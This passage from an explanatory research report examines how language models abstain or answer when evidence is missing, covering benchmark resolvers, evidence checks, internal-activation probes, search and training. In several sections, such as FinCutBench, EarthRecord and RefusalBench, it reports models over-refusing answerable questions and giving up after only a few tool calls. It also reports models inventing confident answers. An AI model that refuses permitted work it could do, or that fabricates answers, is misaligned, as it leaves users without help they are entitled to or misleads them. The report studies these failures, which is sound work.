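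These questions have no market of their own, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolves them from news articles. It reports whether the question is resolvable, what the answer is and exactly when the answer became known. Its instructions are to "prefer precision over recall" and to return "resolvable=false" if it is uncertain. An article must state the event explicitly, and the model may not infer it. The model must also return "resolvable=false" if it cannot establish exactly when the answer became known, even when the answer is clear.

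A single report can be enough for "Yes", but "No" usually depends on the absence of one. The instructions call for "No" if the event did not happen within the period, but for "resolvable=false" if it is "not reported", so a resolver could follow either rule if no newspaper mentions the bridge again. After the deadline, the resolver can at least search for later reports, which a model answering on 14 March cannot do. A lack of reports is fairly good evidence that an event did not happen if it would have made national news, but much weaker evidence for a local bridge.

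Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then checks the times. In one example in its instructions, NASA calls off a rehearsal on 3 February, and the question is whether it will complete one before 16 February. The answer stays open until the deadline because plans can change again: "a delay announcement is evidence of No, not determination of No." The same rule applies to the report of a faulty bearing in the bridge example.

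### How often the resolver is wrong

The resolver answered 2,152 of the 2,344 questions and marked the other 192, or 8.2%, as unresolvable. The unresolvable share varied with the model that wrote the questions, from 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 14.0% for Llama-3.3-70B.

People checked about 20 questions from each of the eight models. The resolver's answer was right in 96.9% of cases, and the date was also right for 95.7% of those. About five of the roughly 160 answers were wrong, so the true error rate could plausibly be between 1% and 7%.

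This check measures wrong answers but not how often the resolver abstained when it could have found the answer. A separate review of 50 unresolvable questions gives some indication. Half failed for lack of data, and another 32% concerned events that are hard to observe reliably. One asked whether at least two women would appear on the cover of *TIME* in a certain period. Two covers are enough to answer "Yes", but answering "No" requires checking every cover from that period. Abstaining was therefore appropriate for a resolver that had only news articles, although anyone with the magazine's archive could easily have found the answer.

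The remaining 18% involved timing, such as official data that came out after the deadline. In some of these cases, the event had happened by the deadline but the evidence arrived too late.

In *CruxBench*, a wrong date can matter more than a wrong answer, because the main score depends only on how the market price moved around that date. French police arrested two suspects in the Louvre case on 25 October, and Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the market had reacted to the arrests, and its question scored only 0.002 bits.

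### When over-refusal is the cheaper error

In a forecasting dataset, an unresolved question usually does less harm than a wrongly resolved one. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.100 on 100 questions. On one of them, she gave a 95% chance to an event that happened, for a score of 0.0025. If the resolver wrongly returns "No", that score becomes 0.9025, and her average rises to 0.109. If the resolver abstains and the question is dropped, her average rises only to 0.101.

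In this example, the wrong answer does about nine times as much harm as the abstention, so the resolver should answer only if it is more than about 89% sure, a confidence threshold like those used in scoring. A wrong answer is also harder to correct than an abstention, because nothing marks it as doubtful, whereas a person can look through a list of unresolved questions.

Over-refusal does more harm when the unresolved questions differ from the rest. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 40 should resolve to "Yes" and 60 to "No". If the resolver correctly settles 95% of the first group and 70% of the second, the dataset will have 38 "Yes" answers and 42 "No" answers, raising the share of "Yes" from 40% to 47.5%. A forecaster whose probabilities were accurate for the full set would then seem to underestimate the chance of "Yes".

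*CruxBench*'s rules for delayed events could cause this kind of bias. The models writing the questions had to specify that a question is unresolvable if the event is postponed beyond the deadline. A question about a bridge that reopened late would then be dropped from the results instead of counting as "No", so forecasters who underestimate delays would look better than they are.

Dropping unresolved questions can also make a dataset easier. Obscure events and detailed figures are harder to find in the news, so the remaining questions tend to be about well-reported events. A model may do well on those but badly on local news, much as the chatbots did worse on the BBC's Hindi questions.

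*CruxBench* gives unresolvable questions a score of zero instead of dropping them, because a model could otherwise benefit from writing vague questions. But zero is the lowest score, so a model is also penalized when it writes a good question that the resolver fails to settle. If each model's unresolvable questions had scored as well as its other questions, the average scores would have been 5% to 16% higher. The order of the models would have stayed about the same, so over-refusal probably did not affect the ranking much.

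The balance changes again if researchers use the resolver's output to test abstention. Each wrong "resolvable=false" would mislabel a question as "Unanswerable", and a model that found the answer would lose points for giving it. People could estimate how often this happens by trying to resolve a random sample of the questions on which the resolver abstained, using archives and official records as well as news. This would also show whether the missing answers are mostly "No".

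## What makes models better or worse at abstaining

A model can avoid over-confident answers simply by abstaining more, so judging a method requires both its accuracy on answerable questions and its abstention rate on unanswerable ones. Some studies report only one of these figures or combine them into a single score.

### Checking the evidence before answering

A developer can have a second model judge whether the evidence is sufficient before the first one answers. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, built such a check for systems that search for passages and answer from them. Passages count as sufficient if they support a plausible answer to the question, and as insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The check does not require the right answer, so it can work on live questions. It assumes the passages are true, so passages it judges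 sufficient can still support a wrong answer.

To test several checkers, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult examples by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, after seeing one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. The published precision and recall imply that 62 of the examples had sufficient passages and 53 did not, which makes it possible to separate the two errors:

| Checker | Sufficient passages recognised (of 62) | Insufficient passages recognised (of 53) |
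|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one worked example | 58 | 49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | 54 | 46 |
| FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper model | 58 | 43 |
| Looking for the correct answer in the text | 47 | 46 |

The method in the last row needs the correct answer in advance. It accepted seven insufficient sets because they contained the correct answer without establishing it, as the articles in *NEOQA* do when only the bridge fact is missing. All of these rates are rough because there are so few examples. Gemini accepted 4 of the 53 insufficient sets, but its true error rate could plausibly be from 2% to 18%.

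If a system is judged only on whether its answers are correct, abstaining whenever a checker finds the evidence insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues reject this rule as "heavy-handed", because leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Some of these answers came from memory, some from guesses and the rest from inference based on partial evidence. In a test of sufficient evidence such as *NEOQA*, however, those answers count as errors, so the rule may be the better choice.

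Their own method combines FLAMe's check with the answering model's confidence. To measure confidence, they sampled 20 answers to each question from each open model and had it judge several times whether the answers were correct. Commercial models gave their two most likely answers, with a probability for each. A logistic regression then used the confidence and the result of FLAMe's check to estimate the risk that the answer was wrong, and the system abstained if that risk was above an adjustable cut-off.

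Adding the check to confidence raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%. The gain was over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA when the system answered about 70% of the questions. Both versions answered the same share of questions in this comparison, so the gain did not come from abstaining more. The check did not help Google's Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset. The model answered only 18.4% of the questions correctly, and the regression gave the check a weight of zero. Joren and colleagues report accuracy at each level of coverage, but they do not separately report how the method changed over-refusal and over-confident answering.

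The method might also do badly on news. FLAMe can read only short texts, so the researchers split the passages into pieces of 1,600 tokens (roughly 1,200 words) and counted them all as sufficient if any one piece was. The *NEOQA* question about Selvia Renek needs facts from two articles. If no piece contains all of those facts, a strict checker would reject a complete evidence set, and the system would be more likely to abstain when it could have answered.

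### Signals of unanswerability inside models

Checking whether a question is answerable may not require a second model, since Slobodkin and colleagues' classifier detected unanswerable questions from a model's own internal activity. But such a classifier may learn patterns specific to one dataset. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) looked for a simpler signal that would also work on other datasets.

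At each layer, a model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Lavi and colleagues averaged the activations over questions that a passage answers and over questions that it doesn't, then subtracted the first average from the second to get a direction. They computed a direction for every layer and for several positions just before the reply, then added each one to the model's activations on a separate set of questions. They kept the direction that most increased the probability of a reply starting with "un", the first fragment of "unanswerable". They score a new question by how far its activations point in that direction, and classify it as unanswerable if the score is above a cut-off.

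The researchers tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, MuSiQue and a set of questions typed into Google, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Within a dataset, the direction-based method reached an average macro-F1 of 83.7% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma, compared with 86.5% and 87.8% for a trained classifier. On unseen datasets, the share of unanswerable questions it detected fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for the classifier.

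The exception was MuSiQue, where the classifier transferred better, by 8 to 12% in macro-F1. MuSiQue is the closest of the four to *NEOQA*, because its unanswerable questions lack one or more passages in a chain. Choosing a new cut-off for each dataset removed most of the loss. So the direction usually ranked questions well, but the score that separated answerable from unanswerable questions varied between datasets. Setting that cut-off for a news assistant would require labelled questions, and perhaps new ones as the news changed.

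Lavi and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour by adding or subtracting the direction while the models were working. These are the average abstention rates at the strongest settings:

| Change to internal activity | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direction added | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Direction subtracted | 19.4% | 2.0% |

Adding the direction nearly eliminated over-confident answers, but only because the models refused almost every question. This mainly moved the cut-off for refusing, and weaker settings gave intermediate rates of both over-confident answers and refusals. The direction seems more useful for detecting unanswerable questions than for controlling the models' replies.

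Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, used an internal signal more selectively. They studied reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, on mathematics problems that lack needed information or have other flaws. They trained a probe, a linear classifier, to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems using the models' internal activity at many points in their reasoning on 2,000 pairs of such problems. The probe's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% for most models by the end.

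A program then ran the probe after each stretch of working. If the estimated chance that the problem was unanswerable passed a threshold, the program inserted an instruction to make no unstated assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if anything needed was missing. It also let the model finish early. The results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems were:

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable, before | After | Correct on answerable, before | After |
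|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The intervention raised abstention a lot and barely changed accuracy, which fell by about seven problems at most. But much of the gain came from problems on which the models had previously given no answer. R1-Distill-Llama-8B ran out of room for its reasoning on 55.3% of the unanswerable problems and invented an answer on 27.8%. The intervention cut these to 23.4% and 15.7%. So only about 12 of the 44 percentage points the model gained in abstention came from fewer invented answers. For Qwen3-8B, the figure was about 4 of 28.

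Abstention also rose on a second set of mathematics problems, and accuracy on the answerable ones fell by less than two points for every model. Liu and colleagues tested the probe only on mathematics problems. A missing quantity in such a problem may be easier to recognise than a missing fact among eighty articles.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The problem that Liu and colleagues tried to fix is common among reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B respectively. Across the 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench*, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have abstained. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, which reasoning training emphasises and in which s1.1 gave more correct answers than Qwen2.5 32B.

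Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. OpenAI's o1 had mixed results when Kirichenko and colleagues varied its reasoning effort. They suspect that training that rewards definite, checkable answers makes models less likely to abstain. In Tülu 3, an open model, abstention fell after the training stage that used such rewards.

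These results mainly concern over-confident answering. Precision was generally high, so the researchers focus on the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. High precision makes widespread over-refusal unlikely, but precision depends on the mix of questions and does not directly measure how often models over-refuse.

One of the 20 datasets, FreshQA, is relevant to dated questions. Kirichenko and colleagues treated a FreshQA question as unanswerable if its answer had changed after the latest of the models' training cut-offs. Models that were more accurate on the other FreshQA questions tended to abstain less on these. Knowing more about the world up to its cut-off did not seem to help a model recognize that an answer might have changed since.

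Size made little difference to abstention in *AbstentionBench*, where Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost the same average. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which tested more than 30 models, likewise concludes that neither scale nor extended reasoning helps. Its results for scale are more varied. Its main measure requires a model both to abstain and to give the right reason. Llama 3.1's score on this measure tripled from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, although its accuracy on answerable questions fell slightly. OLMo 2 rose from 5.1% to 19.3% between its smallest and largest versions, but its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at 7 billion parameters. Qwen 1.5 stayed below 17% at every size, although its larger versions were much better at answering. The conclusion about reasoning rests on one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which gained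 less than one percentage point from up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning.

*NEOQA*'s results with step-by-step instructions were also mixed, so extra reasoning when answering has no consistent effect on abstention. There is stronger evidence that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining, but it comes from models released by early 2025.

*RefusalBench* better shows the trade-off between answering when a model should abstain and refusing when it could answer. It altered answerable questions or their passages in 176 ways, some mild enough that a careful reader could still answer. On single-passage questions, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of those it should have abstained on, but refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Across models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so a model that made fewer errors of one kind usually made more of the other.

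The average response rates reveal a more serious weakness when there are several documents:

| | Answered when the question was answerable | Answered when information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | 66% | 12% |
| Several documents | 54% | 57% |

With one passage, the models clearly answered less often when information was missing. With several documents, they answered slightly more often when it was missing, so on average they did not distinguish the two cases. The answerable questions contained mild flaws, which may have led some models to abstain, and the base questions differ between the rows. Even so, the second row is closer to the task of answering from a set of news articles.

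### Newer models and over-refusal

None of the models in these studies is newer than 2025. Some models from 2026 make the opposite error much more often. *FinCutBench* (2026) tests financial knowledge with 1,800 questions from January to September 2026. Each question has four options and a right answer. In one version of the test the model has to choose, and in the other it can reply "I don't know":

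| Model | Correct when forced to choose | Chose "I don't know" | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% |

When GPT-6 Astra could abstain, it almost never gave a wrong answer, but it attempted only 3.6% of the questions. When it had to choose an answer, it got more than half right. Its caution is sensible if a model should answer only when it is certain. But if a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, it would have scored about 8 points per 100 questions by always answering and only about 3 with its abstentions. The comparison has no unanswerable questions, so it does not show how well any of these models can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

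*EarthRecord* (2026) includes both kinds. It gives AI agents questions about changes in land use, which they answer with satellite images, maps and other tools. Twelve of the questions lack enough evidence to answer, and each model attempted them three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained in 5.

Some of the cautious models also abstained on questions that the evidence does settle. On questions about recognising what is in a place, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra abstained in 30% to 43% of attempts. The difference was largest on the 41 of these questions that need a map. The last column counts an abstention as wrong:

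| Model | Abstained | Correct when it answered | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.3% | 92.4% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.5% | 98.0% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66.7% | 85.4% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8.1% | 77.9% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.9% | 75.9% | 69% |

On the recognition questions, these models typically abstained after two or three tool calls, mostly without looking at an image, whereas they made five to ten calls when they answered. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of the questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. So the evidence was available for at least those 12, and GPT-6 Astra had not looked for it.

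Satellite images are very different from newspaper articles, and twelve questions are too few to rank models on how they handle insufficient evidence. But strong recent models clearly don't always err on the side of answering. The closely related GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol behaved very differently, so the tendency to abstain can change a lot from one release to the next.

### More searching

GPT-6 Astra might have done better if it had searched further. But searching has its own drawback when no search can settle the question. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* compares nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?", ask about unknown facts, contain false premises or leave out necessary details.

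Search improved accuracy by much more than it reduced abstention, and one small model, Hermes 3 3B, accounts for most of the reduction:

| Models | Search | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | No | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| All nine | Yes | 68.8% | 47.7% |
| Without Hermes 3 3B | No | 58.0% | 52.7% |
| Without Hermes 3 3B | Yes | 70.7% | 50.2% |

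Search made most of these models only a little more likely to answer when they should not. But Hermes's abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5% with search, while Kimi K2's rose slightly. The averages in the table are calculated from the results for each model. The paper gives an average abstention rate of 54.7% without search, which does not match those results.

Joren and colleagues found larger drops when they gave models passages from a search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Part of the drop was appropriate, because the passages answered some of the questions. The researchers suspect that the mere presence of relevant-looking text also makes models more confident.

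Whether models abstain seems to depend heavily on the kind of text that a search returns. The over-searching study used a language model to sort the documents found for unanswerable questions by whether they appeared to support an answer or indicated that there was none, for instance by stating that a fact is unknown. Six models abstained on 16% to 20% of the questions when a search returned only documents that appeared to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when it returned only documents indicating that there was none. The two groups contained different questions, so the documents may not explain the whole difference.

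Only 13% to 22% of the documents found by the search indicated that a question had no answer. News has a similar imbalance. A local paper will report that a bridge has reopened, but it will seldom report that nobody knows whether it has. To correct the imbalance in the search results, the researchers added ten artificial documents indicating no answer for each question. Abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search often ranked these documents too low. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 70.9%.

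More searching also stops helping after a point. With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches, while abstention on unanswerable ones kept falling as the limit rose to 19. Raising the same model's reasoning effort from low to high had almost no effect. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, or about three questions, and abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, or about seven questions.

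The six models did not abstain more often when given an older collection of documents. They abstained on 47.9% of unanswerable questions with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 50.2% with a 2025 copy. Their accuracy on answerable questions was about the same (71.1% with the 2018 copy and 71.4% with the 2025 copy). Conversation history can also affect abstention. GPT-4o mini abstained less after a series of answerable questions than after a series of unanswerable ones.

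The most useful remedy in the study was telling the models to assess whether a question was answerable before answering it, which resembles a separate check of the evidence. This raised average abstention from 50.2% to 61.5% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%, a good trade for most purposes. Prompts that only encouraged abstention or gave examples of it had similar effects. With every remedy, the models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

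All these questions were unanswerable in principle, so the study does not measure how often another search would find an article that settles the question and prevent an over-refusal or a guess.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can also change the model itself. Zhou and colleagues trained small models on TimeQA, a dataset of more than 20,000 questions about facts that change over time, such as who held a post in a given year. Each question comes with a long text, but the text does not always contain the answer. The researchers had OpenAI's o1 write out its reasoning for a few thousand questions and kept the examples with the right answer, 2,119 from the easier half of TimeQA and 1,045 from the harder half. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's replies and training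 makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The program gave 1 point for a correct "No Answer" and up to 2 points for a correct answer, half for an exact match and half for overlapping wording. Abstaining when the articles settled the question, or answering when they didn't, earned none of these points. Replies also earned half a point for correct formatting, which does not affect the choice between answering and abstaining.

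These rewards favour answering. If a model always finds the right answer when there is one, and u is the probability that the question is unanswerable, answering earns 2(1 − u) on average and abstaining earns u. Abstaining therefore earns more only if u is above two thirds. A model that is worse at finding answers should abstain at a lower u, but wrong answers still carry no penalty. Only 12.4% of the questions in the easier half of TimeQA were unanswerable.

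After training, the model gave exactly the right response to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones. GPT-4o scored 40.0% and 30.0%, and o4-mini did slightly better than the trained model, with 44.1% and 37.1%. These scores appear to cover both answerable and unanswerable questions. Zhou and colleagues count correct and incorrect abstentions separately but do not report accuracy on answerable questions alone.

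Reinforcement learning produced more correct abstentions than imitation alone on the easier half, but on the harder half the model avoided abstaining and over-confident answers rose sharply. When the researchers increased the share of unanswerable training questions to 50%, the model abstained on every question.

The skill did not carry over to other subjects either. These are the results on SQuAD 2.0 before and after training on the easier half of TimeQA:

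| Model | Training | Correct abstentions (of 1,531) | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 193 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Imitation of the correct answers | 1,062 | 330 |

After reinforcement learning, the small model almost never abstained on SQuAD 2.0, so it lost nearly all its correct abstentions along with nearly all its over-refusals. Imitation made the larger model abstain more, which seems to have done more good than harm, since it added 869 correct abstentions and 311 over-refusals.

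A model trained on a large share of unanswerable questions does not necessarily abstain on everything. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) describes a method for training a model using a strong and a weak teacher model. For the version based on Llama, 49.9% of the SQuAD 2.0 training questions were unanswerable. It abstained on 73.0% of the unanswerable test questions, and a version based on Qwen3 abstained on 71.6%. Both also had better answer scores than the rival distillation methods and the strong teacher. Unlike the results in the table, these come from the dataset used for training, so it is unclear whether the skill would transfer to news.

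General training for helpfulness also affects abstention. Muhamed and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 2 before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. On average, this training raised accuracy on answerable questions by 10.2 points and correct refusals by 2.8 points. The 7-billion-parameter version accounts for the whole average gain in correct refusals. Its correct refusals rose by 11.6 points, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell by 4.0. The results support the researchers' description of abstention as trainable, but the benefit varied between versions.

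The training data for *K2-Horizon* teach it to abstain on undated questions and on questions that depend on a product's version but do not specify it. The developers also trained one copy of the largest model to follow instructions and abstain, then merged it with copies trained in other skills. The headline results cover coding, reasoning and tool use, so they do not show how the abstention data changed either kind of error.

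The rule on undated questions should make a model less likely to treat the end of its training data as the present. It could also cause over-refusal, because someone who asks "Who is the mayor?" nearly always means the current mayor. In tests with news articles, the date is often given beside the question rather than in its wording. A model that has learned to look for a date only in the wording might abstain even when it has the date and an article that settles the question. Developers could check for this by asking the same questions with the date in the wording, with the date beside the question, and with no date.
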